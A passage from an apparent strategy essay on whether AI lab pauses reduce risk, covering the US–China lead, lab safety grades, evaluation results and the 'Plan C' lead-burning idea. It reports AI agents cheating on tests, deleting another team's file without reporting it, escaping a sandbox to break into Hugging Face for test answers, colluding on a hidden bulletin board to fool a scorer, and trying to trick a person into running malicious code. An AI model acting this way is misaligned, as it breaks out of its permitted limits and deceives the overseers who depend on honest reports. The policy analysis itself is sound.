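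Relaxing the controls would close the gap much faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. During a pause, American labs would need fewer chips for training, and Nvidia would have more reason to seek customers elsewhere. For now, sales to China look unlikely, because Nvidia announced on 17 November that it was halting them and Beijing had been blocking imports of the company's chips.

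### Whether Chinese labs follow or find their own way

An American pause would slow Chinese labs only to the extent that their progress depends on American models and methods.

In the same October discussions, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that the gap would widen to nine months without distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers believe that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes these measures and the chip rule together as a sudden threat to the way Chinese companies have long developed models.

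But a lab that stays nine months behind the leader is improving as fast as the leader. The DeepSeek estimate therefore shows that distillation shortens the lag, but not how fast a Chinese lab could improve with no leader to follow. Even without distillation, a Chinese lab could still read American papers and see from each American release what is possible. A national pause would cut off new papers and releases.

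There is also some evidence that Chinese developers can advance on their own. Everlyn and colleagues consider Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance, the best video-generation model in the world, so ByteDance had no better American model to copy. China also leads in research publications, with 41% of the top papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index. And the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

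These examples make it hard to believe that Chinese progress would stop. But they don't show that a Chinese lab could advance the frontier of general-purpose models as fast as American labs do, since no Chinese lab has led yet.

### How long a national pause could last

If American labs lead by *L* months of normal progress and Chinese labs work at a fraction *f* of their usual speed during the pause, the lead lasts *L*/*f* months, because Chinese labs close *f* months of it each month. With a six-month lead, the pause can last six months if Chinese labs keep their full speed and twelve if they move at half speed.

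This assumes that Chinese labs slow down on the first day. They could instead keep copying the American models and methods that were already public, and would slow down only as they ran out of things to copy. Suppose they start at full speed and the help they get from copying shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. If *f* is the fraction of full speed they can manage with nothing left to copy, the lead lasts *L* × ln(1/*f*)/(1 − *f*) months, where ln is the natural logarithm.

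| American lead | Speed without copying (*f*) | Months until the lead is gone, if copying ends at once | Months until the lead is gone, if copying continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 months | 50% | 6 | 4.2 |
| 3 months | 25% | 12 | 5.5 |
| 6 months | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| 6 months | 50% | 12 | 8.3 |
| 6 months | 25% | 24 | 11.1 |
| 9 months | 50% | 18 | 12.5 |

So even if Chinese labs depend heavily on American ones, a six-month lead allows a pause of about a year unless the United States can stop the copying. Gan's two-country model, in which a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, corresponds to an *f* of about 20%. Blocking distillation before a pause would allow more time, but Chinese researchers would keep what they have already learned from published papers.

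The real limit would probably be shorter. A government that wanted to resume while still two months ahead would have to end the pause earlier, and labs would need time to restart. A Chinese lab that stole the best American model could erase the lead overnight. The Chinese government might also treat the pause as an opportunity and give its labs more money and chips, in which case *f* could exceed 100%.

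Milder slowdowns use up the lead too. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that applying this wait to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Chinese labs kept their pace, the longer delay could use up most or all of the present lead. By contrast, in Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

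### Whether China would slow down as well

These calculations treat China as a follower that takes any opportunity it gets. Amodei largely shares that view and doubts that China would join a pause.

There is little public evidence that China is willing to slow down. In September 2026, both governments were expressing concern about AI's risks while China was narrowing the gap, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). That month's state visit produced an incident hotline, which could help the two governments deal with an accident but doesn't commit either to slowing development.

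Chinese companies are spending more on AI. Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60% in the third quarter of 2026, to $7.6 billion, largely for AI infrastructure, Chan reports. Yet people who doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence can point out that Beijing has turned away Nvidia's chips, which a government determined above all to get there first would be unlikely to do. Beijing may instead want an industry that no foreign government can cut off, even if that slows its labs for a few years. In January, Chinese technology leaders played down expectations of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). But they may simply have been describing their shortage of chips, which would hold them back even if they were racing.

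China may also be competing to supply the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, distinguishes this goal from reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models, because users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage", partly because inspections and release tests would make it hard for American companies to offer open-weight models.

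That is a reason to worry about particular safety rules, but a weak objection to pausing frontier training, because an American company could stop training stronger models and still publish the weights of an existing one. Download counts are also weak evidence of who would build a dangerous model first. If China's main aim is to have the world use its models, it might push ahead less during an American pause than Leavy fears, since it can pursue that aim without having the most advanced models.

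Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, agrees with the critics that the American lead is short but draws the opposite conclusion. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and that the lead is "nowhere near that long". Domestic measures are therefore not enough, and the United States probably needs an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. If the lead were six months and Chinese labs could move at half their usual speed on their own, the negotiators would have between eight months and a year.

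## Whether safety-focused labs are more careful than their rivals

If Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI or Google would probably take the lead. If every American lab paused, a Chinese lab eventually would. The replaceability argument requires these successors to be less careful than the labs they replace. A lab can be careful in one way and careless in another, so it helps to separate five things that outsiders can at least partly check:

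- policy: what the lab has promised in writing to do as its models become more dangerous;
- model behaviour: how often its models cheat or break rules in tests;
- resources: how much staff time, computing power and money it spends on safety;
- incidents: what has gone wrong, and what the lab did next;
- costly choices: what it does when the safer option loses it money or time.

### Grades for nine labs

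The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes twice a year. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators. It used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 points and an F as 0.

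| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas, largely because of its transparency, technical research, governance and relatively well-established safety framework. OpenAI led in risk assessment, where it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more outside testers. The reviewers also found weaknesses in how Anthropic's closest rivals make decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives'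 agreement.

Anthropic is slightly ahead on written policy, but all of the top four companies have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause alone. The grades also partly measure disclosure, so a company that is careful in private but publishes little can score poorly. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is larger than the usual disagreement among reviewers. No one knows how much a lab's move from a C to a C+ reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

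### Which rival to compare with

Anthropic scores 0.38 points higher than OpenAI, 1.56 higher than the average of the other eight companies and 2.33 higher than Mistral. If OpenAI would take the lead, only the first gap matters much, and defending the argument with the average rival makes the gap look about four times as large as it is.

In the first example of the five-number model, a rival doubled the risk from 10% to 20%, and a pause broke even at a one-in-three chance of a general slowdown. If the lab that actually took the lead would raise the risk to only 12%, the pause would break even at a 14% chance of a slowdown.

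Nobody knows for certain which lab would take over, though, and an unlikely successor can matter a great deal if it is reckless enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI has a 60% chance of taking over, Google 30% and xAI 10%, and that the risk under each would be 11%, 12% and 30% respectively. The average risk is then 13.2%, 3.2 points higher than under the careful lab, and xAI's small chance of leading accounts for 2 of those points. The break-even rises to about 20%. The argument can therefore hold even if OpenAI isn't reckless, but its defender needs to explain how a reckless lab would get ahead of both OpenAI and Google.

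Only the most careful of the labs that could plausibly lead can argue that every possible successor would be less careful. If OpenAI paused and Anthropic took the lead, for example, these grades suggest that the new leader would be slightly more careful.

The premise that rivals are less careful has more support when applied to a pause by the whole United States. The best Chinese scores, 0.88 for Z.ai and 0.87 for Alibaba Cloud, are less than half of Google DeepMind's. Neither company has published a safety framework, nor has DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute says the three companies' ratings mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership, and it calls leaving everything to the government "complete passivity".

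That criticism may be too harsh. A company that has to follow state rules could be more careful than one with a long voluntary policy that it can rewrite, and grades based mainly on what companies publish would miss this. The institute also didn't grade Moonshot, although Moonshot's Kimi models make it a likely Chinese successor. American companies don't always score higher than Chinese ones, since xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

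### How the models behave

A lab's policies describe what it intends to do, and tests of its models show some of the results. OpenAI has recently done better than Anthropic on such tests.

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published the first results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which include cheating rates for 20 models. A model cheats, in this sense, when it exploits a loophole to get a good result instead of doing the job. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

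OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and three other OpenAI models had the next-lowest rates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. The four models with downloadable weights cheated in between 16.6% and 44.1% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) names the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot, along with Nvidia, as the makers of models in this group.

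If OpenAI took the lead from Anthropic, the new leader's best model would cheat less often, at least in this test. The margin of error is wide, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

A few months earlier, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found roughly the opposite order. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes hacking tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted area. An automated monitor searched the records for rule-breaking, and probably missed some. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, its GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and its GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude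 Opus 4.7. Chance alone could explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but probably not the larger difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4.

METR also reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had previously evaluated, Forkast reports. So OpenAI made the worst model in one evaluator's records and, within months, the best in another's. The tests differ, so this doesn't measure how much OpenAI improved, but it suggests that a lab's ranking can change quickly.

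Gray Swan's own figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The gap between those two Google models is 55 percentage points, compared with just over three between the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that how a lab trains a model largely determines how often the model cheats. A rival that took the lead after a year would do so with a model that nobody has tested yet.

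The ranking changes with the hazard too. Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. Attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, according to Faisal.

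A low rate may also partly reflect a model's guess about the test, since a model that guessed correctly might behave well only while it expected to be checked. In one assessment by the evaluator Apollo, described by Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed at what the testers were measuring, and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples where it did so.

### The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's own

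In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual refusals to help with hacking. The test, ExploitGym, should have run offline, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in software OpenAI used to fetch code packages, and reached the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because its servers held the answers to the test.

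Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that its agents were responsible. The show notes for *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026), a computer security podcast, list an independent assessment by METR and the research group Redwood.

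In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He granted that they had done little economic damage, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

OpenAI responded with stricter security and its August training pause, and it paused again in September after further incidents.

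Claude had also attacked real outside systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote to Congress that these incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not evidence that Claude had misaligned goals. It later backed away from this claim. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes nine criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, one of which concerns the letter. Amodei has since conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better.

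In September Amodei said the incidents at Anthropic and other companies were similar to OpenAI's but less severe, and he urged every frontier lab to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. He also committed Anthropic to working with embedded evaluators. These outsiders have access like an employee's, check whether the company follows its safety practices, and report incidents. Anthropic made this commitment without waiting for its rivals and had begun working with evaluators by November. The six-week training delay came later.

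The public record makes OpenAI's failure look worse, which gives the premise some support. But the record covers only a few events, and the judgment that Anthropic's were milder comes partly from Anthropic's chief executive. A lab that runs more agents on harder tests will probably have more escapes, and one that searches its records more thoroughly will find more of them. Anthropic also first blamed a badly configured test, which does not suggest that it was clearly more careful.

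*UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in other tests that summer, agents from both companies took unauthorized actions, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code.

### Spending on safety and giving up revenue

Resources are the hardest of the five to compare, because the labs describe them in different ways. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and explaining AI's risks, but gives no number. OpenAI's figure for its monitoring is a share of computing cost, while the figure for Anthropic's training delay is a headcount, so the two can't be compared. The difference is clear only at the low end, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

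Staff attitudes are a rough measure of how careful a lab is. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google, which is a far larger company. Concern about the pace of AI therefore seems more common at Anthropic, though many OpenAI employees share it.

Calvin's list of criticisms concentrates on what Anthropic spends on moving faster. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing its own chips and heavy use of its own computers to speed up AI research. Amodei's reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, is that these are ordinary business and older than his call for a slowdown. He thinks a list of what Anthropic did for safety at its own expense in the past year would "far outweigh" Calvin's. His examples include:

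- supporting SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, and arguing for a stronger version when regulation was politically unpopular;
- strict biological safeguards on its models;
- delaying the release of its Mythos model;
- refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting export controls;
- its dispute with the Pentagon;
- giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz agrees that these choices hurt Anthropic a great deal, though he thinks other legitimate considerations forced it to make several of them. He also notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Amodei as differing from the rest of the industry in calling for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release.

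This is better evidence for the premise than Anthropic's descriptions of itself, because a company that cared only about profit would have made fewer of these choices. It still has to be weighed against what OpenAI gave up in the same year, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped its most advanced training. Some of Anthropic's political work also counts against the premise. Calvin objects to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei concedes mistakes here too, but defends the changes to Anthropic's safety framework as necessary flexibility.

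### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

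*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the three charges that the center added in its announcement: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, has dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories, who disagree about almost everything else, include the founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible, the heads of several groups that want to stop it, and Oliver Hart, the economist who co-wrote *Exit versus Voice*.

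The statement doesn't directly contradict the premise, because a lab can be unsafe and still be safer than its rivals. Several people evidently hold both views. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs it, signed the statement four months after the institute ranked Anthropic first. David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded the companies, also signed. The experts' highest overall grade was a C+. Their highest grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI, was a D+, which both Anthropic and OpenAI received.

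A more direct challenge comes from Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports his view that both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. In an interview that month, Amodei insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon almost immediately rejected this, according to Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in his post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Coxon's is only one account, but few people can compare the two labs from experience.

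Even Anthropic's safety staff do not think the problem is under control. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, responded that he considered today's models low risk but shared the worry about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that making powerful AI reliably safe was an unsolved problem.

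If nobody knows how to control advanced AI systems, the differences between labs may be small compared with the danger they share. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 45% if the careful lab builds such a system first, 50% if its rival does, and 5% under a general slowdown. A difference of five percentage points would still mean an enormous number of lives, so someone certain that nobody would join a pause should want the careful lab to stay in front. But if the careful lab has an even chance of being first, pausing lowers the risk as long as the chance that it leads to a general slowdown is above about 6%.

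Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good if AI safety mostly takes competence and real concern about the future, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder. The premise that rivals are less careful therefore matters most to people who are fairly optimistic about the technical problem.

### Why each lab thinks it is the careful one

OpenAI began with a version of the replaceability argument. In 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.) They and others founded OpenAI that year as a safer alternative. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, he writes, to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company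 didn't exist. Musk launched xAI in 2023, arguing that the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, and the company received an F three years later.

All of these founders may have been sincere, and some may have been right about the lab they meant to improve on. But if careless labs believe they are careful nearly as often as careful labs do, an outsider can learn very little from that belief. Suppose 90% of careful labs think they are careful, and so do 80% of careless ones. An outsider who gave a lab a 50% chance of being careful should raise that only to 53% on learning that the lab thinks it is careful.

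There are reasons to expect the two percentages to be close. People who doubt that they would build AI more safely than others rarely start a company to do it. Employees who lose faith in their lab's caution tend to leave, as Coxon did, so those who remain agree more with each other. The belief that their lab is safer is also convenient, because it lets the lab justify its most profitable option on safety grounds. Constantin reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

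Anthropic's safety framework requires it to publish a comparison with its competitors. This gives outsiders something to check, but Anthropic both makes the comparison and benefits from the result. Embedded evaluators could make a better comparison if rivals also admitted them, as a White House accord has recommended for the whole industry. An organization with people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI could compare how the two labs behave when a safety test conflicts with a deadline, which neither company can credibly do itself.

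## What a careful lab can do with a lead

Even if Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI and Google, its lead makes the world safer only if Anthropic can use it to reduce risk in ways it couldn't from behind. Defenders say a leader can do safety research on the strongest models, pause for a while before rivals catch up, shape the law, and set practices that other companies copy. Scott Alexander has built a strategy around pausing just before rivals catch up.

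### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, adapts lettered plans from the AI Futures Project. His Plan A is to work for a global pause, which he hopes would last decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on raising human intelligence, or governments would strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. Plan C is for a world where nobody arranges a global pause and the race continues.

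In Plan C, the leading companies are "alignment-pilled", meaning that they take the alignment problem seriously. They pause together and "burn the lead", using their joint lead over the best company that isn't alignment-pilled to do alignment research. They then release a superintelligence they hope is aligned just before that company would overtake them. The pause could last six months if one careful company were six months ahead of everyone else, or two months if two careful companies had a joint lead of two months.

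Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can stop the race. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks Plan A probably won't happen, so in a large share of the futures where humanity survives, somebody carries out Plan C well.

Alexander therefore objects to stopping now. Plan C depends on the careful companies being as far ahead as possible, having good alignment teams and being willing to stop when the time comes. SURA's supporters want those companies to stop today and their safety-minded employees, including those who work on alignment, to resign. If only careful people comply, the companies that later reach the brink of superintelligence will be the ones least inclined to stop there. He thinks SURA's supporters are giving up this fallback for a tiny improvement, or none, in Plan A's chances.

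Mowshowitz agrees that we should prepare for Plan A to fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks only extreme versions of SURA would damage Plan C. He expects actions that support one plan to mostly help the other too, though less. For example, a resignation that alarms the remaining managers might make them more willing to stop later.

Plan C also has a drawback before any pause begins. Vitalik, who rejects the plan on moral grounds too, begins a summary of it with the careful companies racing to widen their lead. If that racing brings the brink of superintelligence three months closer and gains a two-month lead, the world loses a month overall. Racing makes sense only if the two months gained at the end are worth much more than the three lost.

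### Why wait for the last moment

Alexander believes they are worth more, because the labs could then do alignment research on AIs that are almost superintelligent, and so very close to the system they fear. Before large language models, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory and toy experiments. The AIs could also do much of the research themselves. Carlsmith considers this automation very important because human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow.

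But AI that speeds up research also shortens the lead. Suppose a careful lab is ahead by *L* months of progress at today's pace. If its rivals' capability research later runs *a* times as fast, they catch up in *L*/*a* months. If safety research then runs *b* times as fast as today, the lab can use that time to do the equivalent of *L* × *b*/*a* months of safety work at today's pace. Waiting therefore increases the amount of safety work only if *b* is greater than *a*, or if the lead grows in the meantime.

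A lab with a four-month lead that paused today could do four months of safety work before rivals caught up. If it paused later, when rivals were working four times as fast, the same lead would last one month. In that month, the lab could do six months of safety work at today's pace if AI had made safety research six times as fast, but only two months of it if AI had doubled the speed.

The careful lab would have a better model than its rivals, which should help *b*. But AI has improved most at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Capability research has benchmarks, and there is no automatic check for whether a model is aligned, so AI may well speed up capability research more than alignment research. Alexander could reply that what the lab studies matters more than how much work it does, and that the lab would learn more from a month with the real system than from four months with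 a weaker predecessor. This is plausible if the worst problems appear only in the strongest models. If they already appear in milder form today, the case for saving the lead is much weaker.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is already following a version of this plan. On this reading, Anthropic races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses and uses its lead to finish the work on alignment. It then gambles on a "pivotal act", a single decisive use of its AI to end the danger from everyone else's. CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month.

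That estimate is pessimistic but plausible, since the gaps between the best American labs have ranged from almost nothing to a few months. A joint lead could be longer. If OpenAI and Google joined Anthropic, the nearest remaining rival might be xAI, Meta or a Chinese lab, and Chinese models are roughly three to seven months behind. The time available under Plan C depends heavily on how many companies count as careful and whether they can agree.

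In the reply to Vitalik that Pace reproduces, Alexander accepts some risk that the careful companies will fail to arrange a pause among themselves. Antitrust law could also prevent them from coordinating. *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) describes an antitrust suit in a California federal court that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind of conspiring to slow AI down at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs argue that most of the coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and the heads of the other three companies agreed with it.

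The suit may well fail. But if public statements of support are enough to get a company sued, a written agreement to stop training is even riskier. A lab that pauses alone avoids this risk because it has made no agreement with its competitors.

Timing is even harder, because a lab that wants to stop at the last moment has to know how dangerous its next model would be and how soon a rival could match it. Well-informed people disagree by years about when the danger could arrive. In November 2026 Decker saw no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, while Amodei had warned in September that a swarm of misaligned agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. These are different disasters, but a lab that believed Amodei would stop long before one that believed Decker.

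Rivals don't show outsiders their best unreleased models, so the lab can't be sure how large its lead is. It may stop too early and be overtaken before its research produces results, or stop too late, after building the system it feared. Irving observes that conditional pauses require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, which companies seldom manage. Plan C would require several companies to do this at the same time, when they had nearly finished an extremely valuable product.

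### Success makes stopping harder

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built its internal research infrastructure, and quit in late summer 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that the company's strategy drifted. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

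*Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026) reports that Zarkesh explains this as a paradox of "competitive altruism". The surer people are that their lab does good, the more strongly they feel that it must lead, and the harder they find it to accept a safety measure that would make it lose ground. This is a serious problem for Plan C, because the belief that justifies building up a lead also makes people reluctant to give it up, and the plan works only if they give up the whole lead just when it is worth most.

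Amodei answers by pointing to Anthropic's record of choices that cost it money, and the company has since added the six-week training delay to that record. Zarkesh accepts that the delay was a real investment in safety. Decker would add that a successful company can afford precautions. Both replies have some force, but a lab that gives up six weeks to fix its safeguards expects to stay ahead afterwards, and nobody has yet seen a lab give up a lead it didn't expect to get back.

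### If alignment takes years

A lead might be too short even if the lab uses it perfectly. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to get the risk very low, and Alexander hopes Plan A would provide decades.

If the work takes years, a careful lab with three months to spare isn't much safer than a careless one with none, so it hardly matters which of them leads. Mowshowitz thinks the people who consider alignment hopeless under Plan C have good arguments, but he isn't fully convinced.

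Alexander replies that if the race can't be stopped, a few months are all anyone will get, and it is better to use them well than badly. That seems right, but it only justifies preparing to use a lead, which a lab can do without trying to widen it. Someone who believes that alignment takes years should be willing to give up quite a lot of Plan C for a modest improvement in the chances of Plan A.

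### The race to the top

Amodei's own case for leading is that a lab can set an example its rivals have reasons to follow, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". This case doesn't depend on a last moment, and in his November essay he insists that the strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Rivals can adopt Anthropic's safety techniques once it publishes them, and they may have to match its practices to attract talented people. Its public analyses of risk also help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

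His main example is the message he asks recruits to pass on to the companies they turned down. He says it works "almost without fail", and that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He names neither the practices nor the companies, so the example is hard to check. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise whatever they think it wants to hear, which would give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits.

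Better evidence is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks. Even CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But Anthropic was behind in this clearest case of rivals copying it. When it published its framework in September 2023, the strongest public model was OpenAI's GPT-4.

This fits two admissions Amodei makes about his strategy. He says that being ahead accelerates the field, and he says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. In an October reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he wrote that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. But a lab can be at the frontier without being first. Moving from second place to first therefore gives a lab some extra influence and makes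 the race faster, though nobody has measured either effect.

Anthropic has sometimes taken a harder line. Nathan Calvin has criticized the company's comment, after a White House accord on superintelligence, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's footnote contradicts this, and he has conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

The more the race to the top succeeds, the more it also weakens the case for leading, because rivals that copy the careful lab become more careful and handing them the lead does less harm. Amodei would contradict himself if he said both that copying works extremely well and that the lab that took over the lead would be reckless, but he can consistently say that copying has begun and has a long way to go.

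Zarkesh doubts that setting an example works very well. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarizes the argument that a lab's example has little effect on companies that don't trust that lab or talk to it. Zarkesh sees the same distrust inside Anthropic. 杨 reports that when OpenAI published data on how its pretraining was improving, Zarkesh thought Anthropic was more inclined to see this as a competitive move than as a sincere attempt to cooperate. If labs see each other's safety measures as tactics, they won't learn much from one another.

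Mowshowitz objects that the "top" Anthropic is racing towards is far from adequate. Practices that barely slow a lab down probably spread most easily, since a rival can adopt a testing policy or publish a risk report without falling behind. The same market pressure gives the rival much less reason to copy a precaution that would delay it by months.

### Influence on law

A law could impose that kind of precaution on every company, whether or not they admire the lab that asked for it. CA23 describes commercial success as extremely useful for influencing policy, presumably because legislators listen to a company that has money, customers and detailed knowledge of the technology.

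Anthropic has used this influence, notably to support California's SB 53. Amodei now proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace frontier development. If passed, a law like this would reduce the danger from careless labs more than any example a careful lab could set.

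But this is a reason to be large and well informed rather than first. Lawmakers also hear from companies in second and third place. And a lab's interests can distort what it asks for, as Calvin believes happened with Anthropic's draft bill. Nate Soares (So8res) argues in his post that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. By that standard, a lab should be willing to risk some of its lead for a law that would slow everyone down.

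### What a paused lab could still do

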